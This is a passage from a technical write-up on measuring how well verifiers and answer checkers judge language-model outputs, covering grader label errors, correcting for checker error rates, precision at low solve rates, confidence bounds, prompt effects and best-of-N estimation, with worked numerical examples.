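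Newer models are better at comparing answers. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-Mini on four sets of answer comparisons, using the benchmarks' own prompts. Its accuracy averaged 91%, against 66% for Math-Verify. One set consists of hard cases and another of science questions, so error rates on plain numerical answers should be lower.

Rules and models also work well together. Huang, Zeng and colleagues applied the rules first and asked a small model only about the answers the rules had rejected. Recall rose by about three points, and precision stayed above 98%.

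### Errors by human graders

Proofs need human labels, which are also imperfect. Mahdavi and colleagues note that the Open Proof Corpus graders are an estimated 90.4% accurate on its test proofs. The majority vote of eight GPT-OSS-120B verdicts already matches the graders' labels on 87.67% of these proofs, so a better verifier has less than three points left to gain.

Suppose the graders' errors are independent of the verifier's. The verifier agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so if v is the verifier's true accuracy and h the graders',

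agreement = v·h + (1 − v)(1 − h).

With h = 90.4%, this gives:

| True accuracy of the verifier | Agreement with the labels | Share of disagreements in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66.2% | 20% |
| 90% | 82.3% | 49% |
| 98% | 88.8% | 84% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

The label errors lower the score of the weakest of these verifiers by about four points and the score of the perfect one by almost ten. As verifiers improve, graders' errors account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

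Solving for v gives GPT-OSS-120B a true accuracy of 96.6%. For GPT-5, whose majority of five verdicts agreed with 90.8% of the labels, the same calculation gives 100.5%, which is impossible. With 292 proofs, chance could explain the excess. The graders and GPT-5 may also overlook some of the same errors, which would make them agree more often than the formula assumes.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier that checks a proof several times, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts, and rejects it if any check finds an error. The researchers ran it with four models on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. They then reviewed, one by one, proofs that the graders had passed but the verifier had rejected.

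| Model | Rejections reviewed | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 supposed false rejections were justified by a critical error, compared with only one in 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The same labels were adequate for identifying the weak model's mistakes but understated the strong models' performance. This evidence is limited because the reviewers were assessing their own method, started from its objections, and concentrated on the kind of disagreement where changing a label could only help it.

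### Correcting for the checker's error rates

If a checker's error rates are known, its effect on a measured accuracy can be reversed. Let a be the true share of correct answers among those a system submits. Let s be the checker's sensitivity (its true positive rate) and f its false positive rate. The checker marks an answer correct in two cases: the answer is correct and the checker recognises it, which happens for a share s·a of all answers, or the answer is wrong and the checker accepts it, which happens for a share f·(1 − a). Therefore

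observed accuracy = s·a + f·(1 − a),

and solving for a gives

a = (observed accuracy − f) / (s − f).

With the two sets of MATH-500 error rates given earlier, the observed accuracies are:

| True accuracy | Rule-based checker (s = 0.896, f = 0) | Model-based checker (s = 0.838, f = 0.336) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| 70% | 62.7% | 68.7% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 78.8% |

At 70%, the model-based checker looks better only because its false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel. It reduces the 50-point difference between the worst and best systems to 25 points, while the rule-based checker reduces it only to 45. A team that measures 68.7% with the model-based checker can calculate the true figure as (0.687 − 0.336) / (0.838 − 0.336) = 0.351 / 0.502, or 70%.

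The recovered figure is less certain than the observed one because dividing by s − f magnifies every sampling error. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give its approximate variance as

[q(1 − q)/M + a²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − a)²·f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)².

Here q is the observed accuracy on M answers, n₁ is the number of correct answers that people labeled to estimate s, and n₀ is the number of wrong answers they labeled to estimate f. With 300 submitted answers, 100 hand-labeled answers of each kind and a true accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is 16 points for the model-based checker and 8 for the rule-based one. If people instead labeled 200 of the submitted answers directly, the margin would be 6 points.

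Choi and colleagues got similar results with real models. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Correcting the judge's verdicts would have taken fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even under ideal assumptions. On a benchmark with images, it would not have taken fewer labels in any pairing. The correction is therefore useful mainly when one set of hand labels can be reused across many evaluations, which requires s and f to be the same in all of them.

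### When the checker shares the verifier's mistakes

The wrong answers that a system submits are the ones its verifier selected, so they aren't a random sample of wrong answers. If the checker misses the same errors as the verifier, it will accept more of these answers than f predicts. This is likely when the verifier and the checker come from the same or related models, and models from different developers may share errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

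Two hypothetical verifiers, A and B, are tested with the same checker, which accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of randomly chosen wrong ones. Verifier B comes from the same model as the checker.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of the submitted answers | 75% | 70% |
| Share of wrong submitted answers that the checker accepts | 10% | 50% |
| Observed accuracy | 73.8% | 81.5% |
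| Accuracy after correction with s = 0.95 and f = 0.10 | 75.0% | 84.1% |

The test ranks B first, although A is better. The correction gives the right result for A but moves B further from the truth. The team can't detect the problem from the observed figures. It needs independent labels for a random sample of the answers each verifier selected.

Errors in a fixed set of labels can distort a ranking in the same way. On the items that Land and Bikel's method flagged as mislabeled, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the faulty labels 78% of the time, while the other reward models agreed 38% of the time. If 5% of a test set were mislabeled, this difference alone would raise the model's score by two points relative to the others. The model's training data may have included data from the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and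 Bikel couldn't tell which from its answers. The effect appeared on benchmarks of preferred responses but not on factual multiple-choice questions.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read Llama and Qwen solutions whose final answers were correct. The readers counted a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step or contained invalid logic, a miscalculation or a misunderstood concept. They ignored small slips that didn't affect the answer and mistakes that the model later corrected. Flawed solutions appeared across models, datasets and selection methods, and were more common on harder problems. Drawing more candidates did not get rid of them.

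This effect appears in the results of two small models that each answered 90 AIME problems. A reward model selected one of 256 candidates per problem. The counts below follow from the rates that Wang, Yang and colleagues report.

| Model | Correct final answers | Flawed solutions among them | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero | 27 | 7 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 25 | 4 | 21 |

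Oat-Zero scores higher on final answers, and Instruct scores higher on sound solutions. Differences of one or two problems can't establish which model is better, but they show that the choice of label can change which model ranks higher in a close comparison.

Flawed solutions with correct answers inflate coverage the most, because a single one is enough to count a problem as solved. If flawed reasoning produces the right answer in 1% of draws, a problem that the generator cannot solve by sound reasoning still has a 92% chance of counting as solved after 256 draws. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy was smaller when people checked the solutions than when a program checked the answers. Some of the apparent room for a better verifier to improve accuracy therefore consists of solutions that a careful verifier should reject.

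These models are old, and the problem may be smaller with models that reason at length before answering. Wang, Yang and colleagues looked at 69 correct answers from one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. In two, the written solution contained an error that wasn't in the model's preceding reasoning, but many of the other solutions left out too much detail to be checked.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) examines the same problem for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. If such a model detects a faulty step, it gives the candidate a low score. When the final answer is right anyway, that low score can only hurt best-of-N accuracy, so a model that missed the fault does better. The team trained process reward models on step labels from three sources and tested them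 on best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on finding errors in ProcessBench solutions.

| Source of the step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether solutions continued from that step reach the right answer | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgment | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human judgment | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two measures produce opposite rankings. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, since only one point separates the best-of-8 results and the human-labeled training set was less than a third the size of the other two. Direct evidence of tolerance comes from ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, where every process reward model from other developers that the team tested found the fault less than half the time. But detecting errors and selecting well can go together, since the team's own 72-billion-parameter model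 did better than all the other process reward models on both measures.

Final-answer accuracy is arguably the right target when only the answer is used. Someone who needs a number benefits equally from a correct one however the model reached it. Answers that are correct by luck don't bias the estimate either, as long as they are as common in use as in the test. Gupta and Joshi also treat the target as a choice, since they count a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive only if the label is supposed to reflect valid reasoning.

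I find this reply convincing for a system that returns only a number.

Labeling candidates by their final answer alone is not enough when someone will read or build on the reasoning, when the task is a proof, or when the answer is easier to guess in the test than in actual use, as with multiple-choice questions. In those cases the evaluation needs a second label for whether the whole solution is sound, at least for a sample of the submitted candidates.

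### How to audit the labels

An audit compares the existing labels with fresh judgments by people who can work out the answer themselves.

1. Write down what "correct" means, and record the checker's name, version and settings.
2. Collect the candidates on which the verifier and the label disagree, in both directions. If the evaluation compares several verifiers, pool the disagreements of all of them.
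3. Add a random sample of the candidates on which they agree, and shuffle the two groups together.
4. Have two graders judge each candidate without seeing the label, the verdict or the name of any model. A third grader settles differences.
5. Apply the changed labels to every verifier, and report the results before and after. If a reference answer changes, relabel all the candidates for that problem.

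Leaving out the sample of agreements can make the result badly wrong, because rechecking only the disagreements can never lower a verifier's score. In a verdict test with 300 problems and four candidates for each, a verifier that agrees with 1,080 of the 1,200 labels has an accuracy of 90%. If graders recheck only the 120 disagreements and find that the label was wrong in 48 of them, its accuracy rises to (1,080 + 48) / 1,200, or 94%.

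The graders also recheck 216 of the agreements, one in five, and find six where the label and the verifier are both wrong. That scales to an estimated 30 among all 1,080 agreements. The corrected accuracy is (1,080 − 30 + 48) / 1,200, or 91.5%, with a margin of error of about two points from the sampling. Choi and colleagues use the same principle to estimate accuracy from partial checks, by sampling at random within each group and then weighting each group by its size.

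The published results should include how many labels changed in each direction and how many the graders could not settle. Evaluators should remove problems with no single defensible answer from the test set for every verifier.

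## Measuring how often verdicts are wrong

Given checked labels, an evaluator can count how often a verifier misjudges individual candidates. Most published scores combine false acceptances and false rejections into one number, even though these errors do very different damage.

### What each score leaves out

In a made-up example, three verifiers judge 1,000 candidates from a benchmark on which the generator is usually right, so 900 of the candidates are correct. The first accepts every candidate. The second, an ordinary verifier, accepts 90% of the correct candidates and 10% of the wrong ones. The third is very cautious and accepts only ten candidates, all correct.

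| | Accepts everything | Ordinary | Very cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted, of 900 | 900 | 810 | 10 |
| Wrong candidates accepted, of 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 11% |
| Precision | 90% | 98.8% | 100% |
| F1 | 94.7% | 94.2% | 2.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% | 50.6% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. A verifier that accepts everything has 90% accuracy here because 90% of the candidates are correct. The cautious verifier scores better on precision, even though it rejects 99% of the correct answers.

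F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. It gives no credit for rejecting wrong candidates, so on this set it ranks the verifier that accepts everything slightly above the ordinary one. (The ProcessBench F1 is a different formula, so it is worth checking which F1 a paper means.)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier rejects. It doesn't depend on the mix of correct and wrong candidates, and a verifier that ignores what it reads scores 50%. But it gives both error rates equal weight. A lenient verifier that accepts 99% of correct candidates and 19% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 90%, and so does a strict one that accepts 81% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones. On a problem with a solve rate of 5%, only 22% of the candidates that the lenient verifier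 accepts are correct, compared with 81% for the strict one.

Which of the two is better depends on what happens to an accepted candidate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) deals with scientific problems where experts examine every candidate the verifier accepts. Because valid solutions are rare there, the paper proposes rejecting as many invalid candidates as possible while keeping false rejections below a fixed limit. A system that submits an answer with no further check instead needs a limit on false acceptances. An evaluation should therefore always report both error rates, even if it also gives a summary score.

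### How precision depends on the solve rate

The precision formula given earlier follows from counting. Of n candidates for a problem with solve rate p, about n·p are correct, and a verifier with true positive rate T accepts T·n·p of these. With false positive rate F, it also accepts F·n·(1 − p) of the wrong ones. Dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances cancels n:

precision = T·p / (T·p + F·(1 − p)).

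For a verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, 10,000 draws give these results.

| Solve rate | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 750 | 75% | 90% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 90% |

The verifier's accuracy stays at 90% whatever the proportion of correct candidates, because it judges 90% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones correctly. But at a solve rate of 1%, there are 99 wrong candidates for each correct one, so the verifier accepts on average 11 wrong candidates for every correct one it accepts. This is the main reason a verifier that does well on a balanced test set can select badly on hard problems. Drawing more candidates also gives more wrong ones a chance to get the top score.

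The same formula is easier to use with odds, the number of correct candidates per wrong one:

odds after acceptance = odds before × T/F.

The example verifier's acceptance of a candidate multiplies the odds that it is correct by nine, whatever the solve rate. At a 1% solve rate, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, so the verifier accepts one correct candidate for every eleven wrong ones. A precision of 90% requires odds of 9:1, which sets a limit on F.

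| Solve rate | T/F needed for 90% precision | Highest acceptable F if T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 10% |
| 5% | 171 | 0.53% |
| 1% | 891 | 0.10% |

A higher true positive rate can't make up for a high false positive rate. If the example verifier accepted every correct candidate, its precision at a solve rate of 1% would rise only from 8.3% to 9.2%.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, which the paper considers realistic for a publication venue, the best independent tool has a precision of only about 16%, meaning that about 16% of the references it flags are invented. This corresponds to a ratio of about nine, as in the example. Varying the share of invented references between 1% and 5% changed each tool's precision but hardly changed the ranking of the tools, which depends on the ratio.

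Precision alone doesn't show how much a verifier helps, because a high share of a strong generator's candidates are already correct. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) therefore subtract the generator's accuracy from the precision and call the difference verifier gain. The example verifier gains 9 percentage points at a solve rate of 90%, 50 at 25%, and 7 at 1%. The researchers tested the measure on 144 pairs of generator and verifier, using rejection sampling with up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

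### Why averages over problems mislead

The formula holds for one problem at a time. Suppose the example verifier checks the same number of candidates for each of two problems, with solve rates of 90% and 10%. If an evaluator pools the candidates, half of them are correct and the precision is 90%. But rejection sampling submits one answer per problem, and that answer is right 99% of the time on the easy problem and 50% on the hard one, for an expected accuracy of 74%. The pooled precision is higher because more of the easy problem's candidates pass, which gives that problem more weight.

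The average false positive rate can mislead even when every problem has the same solve rate. Suppose ten problems each have a solve rate of 10%, and two verifiers each accept 90% of the correct candidates on every problem. Verifier A accepts 10% of the wrong candidates on every problem. Verifier B accepts no wrong candidates on nine problems and all of them on the tenth.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
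|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, pooled | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate, pooled | 10% | 10% |
| Precision, pooled | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy when the system submits the first accepted answer | 50% | 91% |

Every pooled score is identical, but B is nearly twice as useful because its mistakes all fall on one problem, which it gets wrong most of the time. An evaluation should report how the false positive rate is distributed over problems, for example as the share of problems on which the verifier accepts more than half of the wrong candidates. Measuring this distribution requires many candidates per problem. The selection test specified earlier has 64 per problem, which is enough for a rough estimate, but a verdict test with two wrong candidates per problem is too small.

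### How the problem and the generator change the error rates

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the two rates vary. They used 15 models, 14 with open weights plus GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each model generated 64 solutions per problem, and the team picked eight for judging, four correct and four wrong where possible. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict without seeing the reference answer.

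To measure difficulty, the team averaged the 15 generators' solve rates on each problem and used these averages to divide the problems into four equal groups. The true positive rate rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while the true negative rate showed no clear trend. The verifiers' reasoning suggests that they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on a hard problem they often reject a correct solution because their own answer is wrong. In the hardest group, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake.

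Precision on hard problems is therefore even lower than a constant T would imply. If T falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on problems with a solve rate of 5% and F stays at 0.1, precision drops from 32% to 24%.

Verifiers were much less likely to catch mistakes made by stronger generators. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. If it accepts 95% of correct solutions in both cases, its precision at a solve rate of 50% is 75% for the weaker generator and 53% for the stronger one, barely above the 50% expected from picking at random. Zhou and colleagues found fewer contradictions and basic calculation errors in the stronger generators' wrong solutions. In these solutions, an early mistake, such as a missed case, tends to carry through an otherwise consistent argument.

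A verifier can therefore close much of the accuracy gap between two generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma-2-9B. Among the solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the difference was 2.5 points.

Some of the change from 32% to 83% may have other causes. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and Lu and colleagues found that models that are more accurate as generators accept wrong answers more often from themselves and their own family, but slightly less often from other families. Zhou and colleagues saw the same decline in error detection with nearly all their verifiers, however, so belonging to the same family can't be the whole explanation.

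Label errors can produce the same pattern. Suppose a verifier has a true F of 10% and a T of 90% for every generator, and the answer checker marks 2% of correct answers wrong. With a generator that is right 30% of the time, the measured false positive rate is 10.7%. With one that is right 95% of the time, it is 32%, because more than a quarter of the answers labeled wrong are really correct. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model recheck the answers that their rule-based checker rejected. Mislabeling alone could explain a rise from 32% to 83% only if about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposedly wrong answers were really correct, which isn't plausible. For smaller differences between generators, an evaluator should recheck the labels before attributing the differences to the verifier.

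The models in this study are no longer current, but the pattern also held for reasoning models and for the much larger Qwen3-235B. A verifier can also be unreliable when it is stronger than the generator. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that the weaker GPT-OSS-120B wrote for two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them, so its accuracy was 85% but its precision was zero. Neither showing GPT-5 a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

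In some settings, nearly all the mistakes are false acceptances. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that can read images. The models answered questions about medical images and then checked their own answers in a fresh session. Depending on the dataset, they accepted between 68% and 76% of their wrong answers. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher for wrong answers than for correct ones (95% confidence interval 51 to 62). A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of correct ones would have about the same odds ratio. If the generator is right 80% of the time, such a verifier has an accuracy of 83%, compared with 80% for accepting every answer.

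These rates probably don't carry over to other subjects. In a comparison of five models, Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The models were also judging their own work. Using a different model as the verifier lowered the false positive rate on all seven types of question, but not enough to make the verifiers reliable.

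### How the prompt changes the error rates

A verifier that is a prompted language model can behave differently depending on its prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues tried several prompts on the same 204 competition proofs, taking the majority of five judgments as each verdict. Under a general prompt, adapted from ProcessBench, the model reviews the solution step by step. Under a strict one, it acts as an olympiad grader who may accept a solution only if it justifies every step rigorously.

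| Verifier | Prompt | Precision | True positive rate | Wrong proofs accepted per correct proof in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | general | 18.3% | 99.9% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | strict | 57.6% | 87.1% | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | general | 41.8% | 95.5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | strict | 94.1% | 45.1% | 0.03 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it as T × (1 − precision) / precision. Because every row uses the same proofs, this value is proportional to the false positive rate. The strict prompt cut Qwen's false positive rate to about a seventh and lowered its true positive rate by 13 points, which is a good tradeoff for selection. It cut GPT-OSS-120B's false positive rate by a factor of nearly 50, but the model then rejected more than half of the correct proofs.

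The strict prompt did badly on the balanced set of problems with numerical answers. Qwen's true positive rate fell from 75% to 16% and its balanced accuracy from 61% to 54%, while its precision rose only from 58% to 65%. This is partly because the labels on that set depend only on the final answer, but the prompt instructs the model to reject loosely argued solutions. Error rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so evaluators should publish the full prompt and choose it using development problems of the same kind as the test problems.

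Small changes to a verifier's prompt can also change its score. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) changed a few words of the instructions to a language model checking ProcessBench solutions, and its F1 moved by up to three or four points. A smaller gap between two verifiers may only reflect how well their prompts suit them.

Khalifa and colleagues also found that many outputs contained no usable verdict. Some models repeated themselves until they ran out of space, and others solved the problem instead of judging the solution. Lu and colleagues discard such outputs, Zhou and colleagues count each one as half an acceptance, and Jin and colleagues allow the verdict "uncertain" and treat it as a rejection. This choice can change the result considerably. Suppose 20% of a verifier's outputs are unusable and the rest have T = 0.9 and F = 0.1.

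| Treatment of unusable outputs | T | F | Precision at a solve rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| discard | 0.90 | 0.10 | 32% |
| count as rejection | 0.72 | 0.08 | 32% |
| count as half an acceptance | 0.82 | 0.18 | 19% |

Discarding the verifier's unusable outputs makes it look better than it is, since a real system has to do something with the candidates those outputs were meant to judge. The evaluation should handle these candidates by the same rule the system will use, and report the share of unusable outputs separately.

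### How many wrong candidates the test needs

On hard problems, a verifier needs a false positive rate well below 1% to be useful, and confirming a rate that low requires a large test. Suppose a verifier accepts none of n wrong candidates. If its true false positive rate is F and the verdicts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − F)^n. The 95% upper bound is the F at which that chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n.

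| Wrong candidates, none accepted | 95% upper bound on F | Lowest solve rate with 90% precision at that bound, if T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 50% |
| 300 | 1% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

One false acceptance raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A test of the minimum size is also easy to fail by bad luck. A verifier with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of rejecting all 3,000 wrong candidates. A team that expects to prove a rate that low should use a test several times larger.

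These figures assume that verdicts are independent, but verdicts on candidates for the same problem are not. A generator that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again. If a verifier overlooks the word "each" in the problem about Tim's cable bill, it will accept most solutions that answer $42, so checking thirty of them provides little more information than checking one.

The loss can be calculated. Let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts on two wrong candidates for the same problem, and let each problem have m wrong candidates. The average of the m verdicts then has a variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would have with independent verdicts, so n candidates are worth only

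n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 300 problems with ten wrong candidates each:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent candidates | Approximate bound if none is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

The equivalent number can't exceed the number of problems divided by ρ, however many candidates the generator draws. At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 problems are equivalent to at most 600 independent candidates, so a tighter bound requires more problems.

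If the verifier accepted some wrong candidates, the evaluator can get a confidence interval by resampling whole problems. The evaluator draws 300 problems at random with replacement, keeps all the candidates for each, recalculates the rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This method fails when there were no false acceptances, because every resample gives zero, and the data can't be used to estimate ρ either. The safe course is then to count problems instead of candidates. With no false acceptances on 300 problems, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the verifier would make at least one on at most 1% of similar problems, given the same number of wrong candidates for each. The average false positive rate can't be higher than that share.

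Two problems are far too few for such a calculation. If we treat the 48 proofs as independent, GPT-5's seven false acceptances give a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 27% for its false acceptance rate, but the rate on a third olympiad problem could easily lie outside that range.

Some verifiers accept answers because of superficial features, so the test should also include empty and irrelevant answers. Results on these should be reported separately from results on the generator's own mistakes.

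The verdict test specified earlier has 600 wrong candidates from 300 problems for each generator. A verifier that accepts none of them has a false positive rate of at most 1% by the cautious count. If T = 0.9 and the same rates hold on harder problems, this bound guarantees a precision of at least 83% at a solve rate of 5%, but only 48% at a solve rate of 1%.

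## Computing best-of-N accuracy

The direct way to measure best-of-N accuracy is to run the system on every problem, check the submitted answers, and average the results over several runs, each with fresh candidates.

In *V-STaR*, a paper on training a generator and a verifier together, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) object that this procedure is noisy and takes a lot of computation. Each run gives only one right or wrong result per problem. If the system has a 50% chance of answering each of 300 problems correctly, the 95% margin of error of a single run is nearly six percentage points, without counting any uncertainty about whether the problems are typical. Ten runs reduce the margin to under two points, but at N = 32 they use 96,000 candidates, and the evaluator has to repeat the runs for every other value of N.

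### Estimating every N from one pool

A more efficient method is to draw one pool of M candidates per problem, then score and label all of them. The evaluator can then calculate how often the system would be right if it drew k candidates at random from the pool.

Sort the candidates by score, highest first, and number them from 0. Let α_i be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The system submits candidate i when the draw includes it and none of the i candidates above it. The other k − 1 candidates in the draw must then come from the M − i − 1 below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(M − i − 1, k − 1) such draws out of C(M, k). Therefore

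best-of-k = [sum over i from 0 to M − k of C(M − i − 1, k − 1)·α_i] / C(M, k).

The sum stops at M − k because a candidate further down has too few others below it ever to come first.

Suppose a pool has four candidates whose correctness, in order of score, is 0, 1, 1, 0. For k = 2 there are six possible pairs.

| Candidate | Correct | Pairs in which it has the top score | Pairs won with a correct answer |
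|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 0 |

Best-of-2 accuracy is 3/6, or 0.50. Coverage at 2 is 5/6, or 0.83, because only the pair of candidates 0 and 3 contains no correct answer. A random candidate is also correct half the time, so this verifier does not improve accuracy on this problem.

The evaluator averages the estimates over all problems, and can use the same pool for every k and for coverage. *V-STaR* popularized the formula but was not the first to estimate best-of-N this way. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) credits an unbiased estimator to OpenAI's 2021 WebGPT paper.

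### Tied scores

The formula assumes that no two candidates have the same score. Verifiers that return a verdict or a mark out of ten often break this assumption, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that such coarse scores have high tie rates.

Ties can make a useless verifier look perfect. Suppose a verifier gives all four candidates the same score, and two of them are correct. Its best-of-2 accuracy is 0.50. But if the data file lists the correct candidates first and the sorting program keeps that order, the formula gives 0.83, which equals coverage. If the file lists them last, the formula gives 0.17.

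The remedy is to replace each α in a tied group with the group's average. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which uses the same estimator for generated images, notes that this is equivalent to breaking ties at random. If the real system breaks ties differently, for example by taking the shortest answer, the evaluation has to use that rule instead.

### Why k should stay well below M

When k = M, there is only one possible draw, so the estimate is as noisy as a single run. For example, the eight candidates for the problem about Tim's cable bill, listed in order of score and marked 1 if correct, are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The estimate at k = 8 is 0 because the top-scored candidate is wrong.

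| k | Best-of-k | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The zero in the last row is due entirely to the $42 solution. If the generator had not happened to write it, best-of-k at the largest possible k would have been 1.00.

The top-scoring candidate in a pool of M determines the result in a fraction k/M of all draws of size k. In the test specified earlier, with 64 candidates per problem and N up to 32, it determines half of the best-of-32 estimate, and the top two together determine three quarters. Confident mistakes are often rare, which makes this problem worse. If a generator produces a certain high-scoring wrong answer once in 200 samples, about 73% of pools of 64 won't contain it, and it will have a large effect on the estimate in the rest.

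The estimate is still right on average, and it is never noisier than one made by splitting the pool into M/k separate draws. A pool twice as large as k therefore gives an estimate at least as precise as the average of two separate runs, and a pool ten times as large gives one at least as precise as the average of ten. Hosseini and colleagues used 128 candidates for best-of-64. That many is acceptable for a result averaged over many problems, because the noise averages out, but too few for conclusions about any one problem.

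### What to report beside the raw figure

A best-of-N accuracy of 80% could come from an excellent verifier or from a strong generator that hardly needs one. Readers can tell these apart if the evaluation also reports single-sample accuracy, which is what a random pick would achieve, and coverage, which is what a perfect verifier would achieve. The verifier's own contribution is the share of the gap between them that it closes:

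share closed = (best-of-N accuracy − single-sample accuracy) / (coverage − single-sample accuracy).

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with verifiers of known quality. A small model answered GSM8K problems with a single-sample accuracy of 20.9% and a coverage at 32 of 77.2%. Each degraded verifier was a perfect verifier with a fixed proportion of its verdicts flipped. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

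| Verifier | Best-of-32 accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | under 1% |
| checks only the format | 21.3% | under 1% |

A verifier that judges 90% of individual candidates correctly thus misses 43% of the available improvement, and one that judges 70% correctly misses most of it. The errors of real verifiers cluster on certain problems, so a real verifier with 90% accuracy could miss more or less than 43%.

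The share must be computed from the three averages over all problems, because a separate share for each problem would be undefined whenever the candidates are all right or all wrong. The share is negative if the verifier selects worse than chance. It is also unreliable when the gap is small. With a single-sample accuracy of 97% and a coverage of 99%, a one-point error in best-of-N accuracy changes the share by 50 points. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) notes that a small gap also leaves any selector little to gain.

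Comparing shares also requires using the same N. Coverage rises with N, so a verifier can close a smaller share of the gap at N = 64 than at N = 8 and still be more accurate at N = 64. If the labels cover only final answers, part of the gap comes from lucky guesses, so a high share can partly reflect the verifier accepting flawed reasoning.

### How easy problems hide a poor verifier

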